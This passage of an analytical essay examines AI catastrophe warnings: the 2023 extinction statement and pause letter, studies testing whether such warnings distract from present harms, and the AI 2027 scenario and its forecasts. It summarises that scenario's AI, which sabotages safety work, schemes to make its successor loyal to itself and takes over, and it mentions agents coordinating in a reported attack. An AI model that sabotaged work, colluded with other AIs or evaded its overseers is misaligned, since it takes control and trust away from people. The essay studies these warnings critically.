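Sceptics tend to cite failed predictions of the end of the world or the collapse of civilisation. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Scott Alexander, one of the reviewers of the Sable story, has replied to arguments of this kind that one can also list worries that proved correct, and asks why AI should be grouped with the failed predictions. For example, engineers warned about the levees of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic before COVID-19. Both sides mostly hand-pick their examples, so their lists can't show how often such warnings prove correct.

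They would also disagree about how to score some cases. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst didn't happen. Like Jonah's warning, this one looks like a failed prediction because people acted on it. Sceptics can fairly answer that any prophet could use this excuse, so it should count only where independent measurements show that the danger was real, as they did for ozone.

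A warning of risk also differs from a prediction with a date. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence than it seems, although the many failed predictions of smaller disasters still count.

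Grba also argues that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so there are no precedents to check a forecast against. If so, this also weakens the argument from failed predictions, which treats Miller's prediction as a precedent for Yudkowsky's.

It seems better to group warnings by their type of evidence than by their imagery. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, and his followers could only wait to find out if he was right. Some warnings about AI rest on equally untestable pictures of the far future. Others imply smaller predictions that outsiders can check much sooner, for example that an AI agent will ignore limits that keep it from reaching its goal.

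## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures. The statement says that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. It is one of the most widely reported warnings about AI, although it contains no imagery, mechanism or date. Critics objected that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Their objection is about the warning's social function, so evidence can count for or against it even if nobody knows how likely extinction is.

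### A letter and a sentence

Two months earlier, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute had published a longer appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories wouldn't stop quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

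The letter asks whether people should automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. Propaganda and lost jobs were already familiar worries in 2023, and only the other two questions suggest a takeover. The institute also called for labels on machine-made content and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The first work cited in the letter's notes is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, although Gebru became a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

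Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first week. They included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, and Elon Musk, who had helped fund the institute. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, though other accounts give more than 50,000.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement asked for much less, with no demand or deadline. In a preamble, the group said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described a scenario in which accumulating harms lead to collapse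 without an AI taking over. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders from Meta had signed.

Such a mixed group could agree on the sentence partly because it gives almost no account of how AI would cause extinction. It doesn't mention takeover, and a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus. The five requirements of a takeover can't be applied to it because the signatories didn't say what the machines would want or do. The statement is therefore hard to refute, and a signature is poor evidence that someone believes any particular takeover story.

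### Why people signed the letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the letter's early signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. Almost none of those who responded had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway.

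The signatories the students interviewed mostly wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to reach the public or prompt regulators to act, and one thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious without losing face with their competitors. Many were worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. A few feared extinction, among them the programmer James Koppel, who thought even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

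This was a small project for a university course, without peer review, and signatories with doubts may have been keener to explain themselves than those who fully agreed. But it shows that some experts signed a warning about losing control of civilisation because they hoped it would draw attention to present harms rather than distract from them.

### From a website to parliaments

Politicians took up the statement within months. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price remarked that the question of extinction had recently reached some surprising places, including the White House and 10 Downing Street. In November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

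Pollsters also asked people whether they agreed with the statement. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a poll from July 2023 in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. In a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year, about 40 per cent did.

The best-known attempt to turn such worries into law was SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The California legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, he also argued that by concentrating on the largest models, the bill overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. That argument is close to the charge of distraction, and here it helped to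 justify less regulation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risk that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. Politicians might have discussed extinction that year without it, since ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and GPT-4 two months earlier, and Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. Von der Leyen quoted the statement, but that does not show that it changed what she did.

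### What the critics said

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which suits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Gebru made similar criticisms that month, as did Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted attention to go to known problems such as biased data and the loss of privacy. (A related suspicion, that such warnings help to sell products, appeared in the headline of the Los Angeles Times (2023) report on the statement.)

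The charge of distraction predates the 2023 statement. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 about a "blind spot" in AI research. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, published in November 2025, still lists distraction from current harms among the standard criticisms of dramatic stories about AI.

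Torben Swoboda and colleagues, the philosophers and other scholars who wrote *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles in the press. In outline, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It helps technology executives to dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
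2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They find little evidence that talk of extinction causes the effects listed in the first, and they reject the second because one problem can gain attention without another losing it. Price similarly asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about how they are connected. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Price used to direct research at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. These ties don't make their arguments worse, but they are a reason to check what evidence the writers leave out.

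The argument is hard to assess because "distracts" can mean several things. The public might worry less about present harms, money and researchers might shift from those harms to extinction risk, or legislators might neglect present harms, perhaps because they hear mostly from people who talk about the future. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a foundation could move all its grants to extinction research without changing public opinion, and an opinion survey would not detect the shift.

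The critics also had different interests. Some ran organisations that study present harms and would gain from more attention to them. But Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative. Meta's leaders had not signed the statement. Extinction talk may suit technology companies because it is remote from their present business, but the charge of distraction can suit them too, because it gives them a reason to reject rules for the most powerful models. These interests do not show whether the statement distracted anyone from present harms.

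### Does the public worry less about present harms?

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the best test of the claim about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

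The study had four groups of participants. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about the benefits of AI, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

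If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, people who read the stories should rate those harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
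| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many is likely to produce some low values by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards.

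The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 is 7 per cent of the scale's range. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms are also increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. People consistently rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The single negative figure is the best evidence for distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. But half the people in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

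The design also has limits that more participants wouldn't remove. People read five headlines once and answered straight away, but critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also score everything in the table at 9, whereas attention in real life is more limited, since a newspaper has only one front page. Hoes herself was cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

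Even with these limits, the experiments weaken the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. A study of this size would probably have found a large, immediate effect if there were one.

### Do extinction messages move people at all?

A message that hardly affects its audience is unlikely to distract them from other concerns. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

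They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. People saw each message about three times on average, in different combinations, and their choices gave each message a score relative to the rest.

Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

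The method exaggerates differences, because one message has to come last even if they all work. It also records what people say would move them, not what they do. The two can differ widely. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so a single clumsy one could lower its average, as happened with mental health.

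Trippenbach and colleagues mostly work for campaigning or policy groups and believe that AI could cause human extinction. They advise talking to the public about jobs and children, and using the resulting pressure to get rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might reasonably worry about a different kind of distraction, in which campaigners win her support by talking about jobs and then use it to fight extinction risk.

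The survey at Harvard suggests that a longer argument can have more effect. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the Sable story, spoke there for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

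People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The median answer rose by one range, from a midpoint of 50 per cent to one of 70, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one, though ten people are too few to show a pattern. Agreement with the sentence from the 2023 statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but it started too high to rise much.

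The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they already thought the risk far higher than most AI researchers did. In a 2023 survey that asked researchers almost the same question, the median answer was 5 per cent. The study had no control group that heard a different talk. People may have felt that they ought to be persuaded, and nobody asked them again a month later. Soares, whose talk was being tested, helped to write the study. It shows that some interested people raised their estimates after an hour of discussion, but it didn't measure whether they then cared less about other issues.

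Together, the studies suggest that warnings of extinction can change people's beliefs without doing much to make them act. This makes it less likely that the warnings have crowded out public concern about present harms. The studies do not establish how the warnings affect people who control budgets or write laws, a much smaller group that may hear the argument at length.

### Where the money went

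Investment in AI companies is one kind of money relevant to the charge of distraction. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this happened alongside the talk of extinction, but think that ChatGPT explains both. That is plausible, since investors who had used ChatGPT could see that it might make money without hearing a warning about extinction.

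The other kind is money for work on present harms, which the critics say extinction research takes away. Swoboda and colleagues rely here on indicators that Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected in late 2023. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI, and its founder, Joy Buolamwini, has criticised the focus on existential risk. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the group $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the statement, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also received more per year than before. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

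These grants are evidence against the idea that funders abandoned work on present harms as soon as extinction became a respectable concern. But interest in all AI issues grew after ChatGPT, so groups working on present harms might have received even more without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money announced in August 2023 was probably under discussion before the statement came out. The figures are now three years old, and a fair test would follow the same funders for several years to see whether those that took up extinction risk gave less to other work on AI.

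Google search data raise the same difficulty. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after coverage of extinction surged in spring 2023, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. Grunewald used a simple statistical model to estimate that interest in extinction had slightly reduced interest in copyright but had no clear effect on most other subjects. The model accounts for the general growth of interest in AI, but its estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected searches for both extinction and the other subjects, and Grunewald thinks something else probably did.

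Newer search figures suggest that the extinction warnings had little effect on the public's interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans' searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, after news reports about a teenager, Adam Raine, who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Critics had charged that the warnings distracted the public from present harms, but a present harm still drew the public's attention two years later.

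Researchers' time is harder to measure than grants. Swoboda and colleagues concede that trade-offs can be real. Someone who thinks bias is the main problem might spend a year removing racist material from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might think the year wasted. Price wants the two groups to work together to avoid inefficient specialisation. No study described here has counted how many people moved between the two kinds of work, or how many would have worked on bias if work on extinction had not existed.

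### Laws and the agenda

New measures on AI have addressed present harms, which one would not expect if talk of extinction had driven those harms out of politics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other faked content. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians can deal with present problems while considering proposals about future ones.

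The list of laws that passed is reasonable evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that extinction pushed everything else aside, but it is weak evidence about anything subtler. It can't show which other laws would have passed if legislators and their staff had spent their time differently. SB 1047 took up many months of work in California, and nobody knows whether that time would otherwise have produced another law, such as one on biased hiring software, or nothing.

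The Bletchley summit fits the critics' view better. By Grunewald's count, three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with misinformation and bias. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming because local air pollution doesn't need an international meeting. The comparison works for dangers that cross every border, but bias and misinformation also cross borders, through products that a few companies sell worldwide.

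Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues extend this criticism to the question of who sets the agenda. They say that prominent governance efforts, including the summit, have put too much emphasis on technical safety and catastrophe. They argue that this has created a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and the harms people already suffer, harms that Freire and colleagues also highlight. The argument doesn't depend on the public being distracted. Even if a minister knows about underpaid data workers and her voters care about them, the people who know most about data work may not be invited to an official meeting about extinction.

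The gap may be wider for poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI does in the global South, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate language models. It also reports that the British House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, although a Lords committee accepted that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out. The Lords' list of immediate dangers included cyberattacks, terrorist material and disinformation, which are mostly matters of national security. A government could therefore stop talking about extinction and still overlook the moderators in Kenya whom Winfield was concerned about.

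Swoboda and colleagues reply to the complaint about executives by saying that the executives were powerful before anyone mentioned extinction, and that many other signatories had no stake in an AI company. Both points are true. But von der Leyen quoted a sentence whose most famous signatories included the heads of the companies she hoped to regulate, and it is fair to ask whether the statement gave those executives a better hearing. Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not settle questions about agendas, funding and regulation.

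Researchers could use legislative records to answer some of these questions. They could identify who gave evidence to committees before and after May 2023, what those witnesses talked about, and which of their proposals reached a vote. They could then compare legislatures that took up the extinction warnings with similar ones that didn't. Until someone does this, the claim that the warnings displaced laws against present harms remains untested, as does the claim that they displaced money and research.

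## The AI 2027 scenario and forecasts that change events

In April 2025, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a takeover story that describes almost month by month how an American company builds a superintelligence by December 2027, and how humanity may lose control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, had worked on forecasts at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. The writers say they aimed for accuracy and weren't recommending anything, but they also hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future. When people act on a forecast, they can make the events it describes more or less likely.

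### From clumsy assistants to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that uses each AI to speed up research on the next. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its training methods than it would with human researchers alone.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times |
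| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with copies working like a company | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

In the scenario, China's government merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 the following February, which leaves China only months behind. OpenBrain's training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it can reward honesty only where someone can check it. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests it had been using its intelligence to sabotage them. In October someone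 leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, summarises the two endings in the podcast episode AXRP *50* (2026). In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and Agent-4 gets the successor it wanted. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to run a joint AI on special chips, unaware that both countries' AIs are working against them, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses briefly and switches to a safer design. The design works, although the company had too little time to be sure it would, and a few people may be left with enormous power.

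The race ending meets all five requirements of a takeover, and explains better than most stories how the AIs would keep their infrastructure running. The AIs have effectively won by the end of 2027, but they don't kill people until robots can run the power stations and chip factories. The story gives a weaker explanation of why they kill people at all. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so little of its resources. He also recalls that the team gave the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

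In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and extend its influence. This detail has aged well, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also ended their own runs to gather information for the others. But Agent-4 is too careful to do anything as conspicuous as attacking another company.

### Marking their own work

The writers have compared the story with events twice. In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the individual results were:

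| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

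The February figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. The writers preferred to average by category, which made their forecast look worse. That is to their credit, but they chose the measures and graded their own forecast.

They have also graded only the easier part of the story, since they say that their account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends and that what follows is much less certain. Accurate revenue forecasts are little evidence about whether an AI will secretly sabotage research. The mistake about China matters more, because the later plot depends on a rival close enough to make OpenBrain afraid to slow down.

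### When do they expect it now?

The writers were less confident in 2027 than the title suggests. They considered it the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, were later. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at practically all mental work was 2028 when the story came out and had moved to about 2030 by early 2026, when Lifland's was about 2035.

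In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier. One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. He thought an uplift of 20 would mark the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code. The wait is then

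5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives roughly May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that this was probably too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add about a year to the wait. Brendan Halstead, who joined the project after *AI 2027*, gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

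In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave an even chance that AI would be doing the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. As of 24 November, the latest timelines update listed by the AI Futures Project was from August. The August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out any delay that governments impose, including one that the warnings themselves might cause.

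### Objections to the model

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made the most technical criticism, which concerned the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete. In one version of the original model, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at a minute or an hour, so the date depends on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on the current ability of AI.

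An AI that never lost its way could work on a task of any length, so an infinite horizon isn't absurd, but forecasters have to justify how quickly AI would reach it. Lifland accepts some of titotal's corrections and credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier, but rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value. The project also admitted to an error in a published graph and has since built a new model that relies less on time horizons. The original forecast's contributors themselves disagreed about the date. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote it, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other contributors did.

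El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacks the premise that AI will improve itself. He says that nobody has seen an AI sustain this without people, and that humans devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. Progress has followed smooth curves as companies have spent more on computing. He also sees diminishing returns, because yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

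The MMLU figures are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The smooth curves are weak evidence too, since *AI 2027* also predicted steady trends until the end of 2026. El Louadi is right that nobody had observed the runaway loop when he wrote in November 2025. Nobody has observed it since, although one part of it has advanced. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that AIs write almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People still choose the research, and it is unclear how quickly AI will learn to do that.

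El Louadi also calls such stories an ideological distraction from the power of a few technology companies. That criticism fits AI 2027 badly, because officials in the scenario worry that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and even the happier ending may leave a handful of people in charge.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in the same month as AI 2027. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies must build products with it, and hospitals, banks and courts must reorganise their work around those products, often under rules that require caution. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control during this process, and they prefer policies that make society resilient over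 policies that try to stop superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argued that people have taken up chatbots much faster than institutions usually adopt a new tool. Slow institutions also wouldn't prevent the scenario's intelligence explosion, because it happens inside one company, which can use AI for its own research without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. Slow adoption is a better objection to the next stage, in which robots transform industry within two years. Factories need land, permits and machinery, so the scenario depends on both governments removing these obstacles because they fear each other.

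The two sides later published a joint statement of what they agree on. They agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They also agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that an AI that capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether and when such an AI will arrive.

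### What a story does that an argument doesn't

Lifland gives two reasons for writing a story. Readers are more likely to finish one and to feel that the danger is real, and writers have to decide what each person would do next. The team drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The second reason mattered when they tried to write a slowdown ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, because they couldn't find a version in which the governments behaved believably. Someone writing an essay in favor of a long pause could have missed this problem.

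A story can also correct a common mistake in forecasting, which is to choose the most likely next step every time and so predict a future that is too ordinary. Suppose that an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63 per cent. A writer can include a surprise to reflect this, but will probably pick the wrong one.

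Many readers of AI 2027 focused on the year in its title, and the writers added a note in November 2025 saying they didn't know when the kind of AI it describes would arrive. They had hoped that critics would write rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best ones, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of AI 2027 in government. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's committee faces the same dilemma in the story, though Vance could easily have learned of it elsewhere.

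The evidence that *AI 2027* influenced Congress is less direct. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an "AGI Safety Act" to require that advanced AI share human values. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* contrasts this with how little lawmakers had understood a few months earlier. The timing is consistent with an influence from *AI 2027*, but also with many other causes, including the rapid progress of the models. Kokotajlo later addressed officials directly. He spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Five days later he called for a slower pace of development at a hearing in New York, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

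### A race that the story could speed up

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, depositors believe a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and their withdrawals ruin it. Merton also noted the opposite case, a prediction that fails because people act on it. If farmers hear that there will be too much wheat, they may plant less and prevent the surplus.

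*AI 2027* could help bring about the events it describes. If American officials read that a few months' lead in AI will decide who rules the world, and that China will steal whatever it can, they might give their companies more support and refuse to slow down. China's leaders might see this and start the crash programme that the story predicted. Companies on both sides would then have less time to test their systems, which would make the loss of control more likely.

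There is good evidence that American officials think this way. Most of the talk at the June 2025 hearing was about the need to win, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. At the hearing where Kokotajlo spoke, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). But the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two and a half years before the story appeared, so the story can't have started the race and at most made an existing fear more vivid.

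No evidence so far supports the next step, in which China responds. The writers concluded in August 2026 that their chapter "China Wakes Up" had not come true. No one has shown that a company cut its safety tests because of the story, either.

In the race ending, almost everyone in both countries dies as a result of the race. A reader who accepts the story's premise and concludes that America must win has ignored this ending. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, drew the opposite lesson at the New York hearing, saying that the United States might be racing to build its own adversary.

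### A warning that could prove itself wrong

For the forecast to be self-defeating, a warning must reach people who can act, they must adopt a precaution because of it, and the precaution must prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened. The first step has occurred, since Kokotajlo has testified to the Senate.

There is little evidence for the second step. The Senate hearing was partly about the Hugging Face attack and ended without agreement on what to do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If Congress does pass a law, the attack will probably deserve more of the credit than the story. The story may still have affected how people understood the attack, because someone who had read about AIs cooperating against their makers had a ready explanation for 700 agents attacking a company together. Researchers could test this by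 comparing how lawmakers who had and hadn't read the story reacted to the same news.

The third step may never be testable without an independent measurement like the one that settled the question for the ozone layer. For AI, the measurement might be how often systems sabotage work when they believe nobody is watching.

The AI Futures Project has now openly tried to use a story for this purpose. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction. Lawfare calls it a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. If governments followed it, the timetable in *AI 2027* would be wrong, which is what its writers want.

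### Stories that machines read

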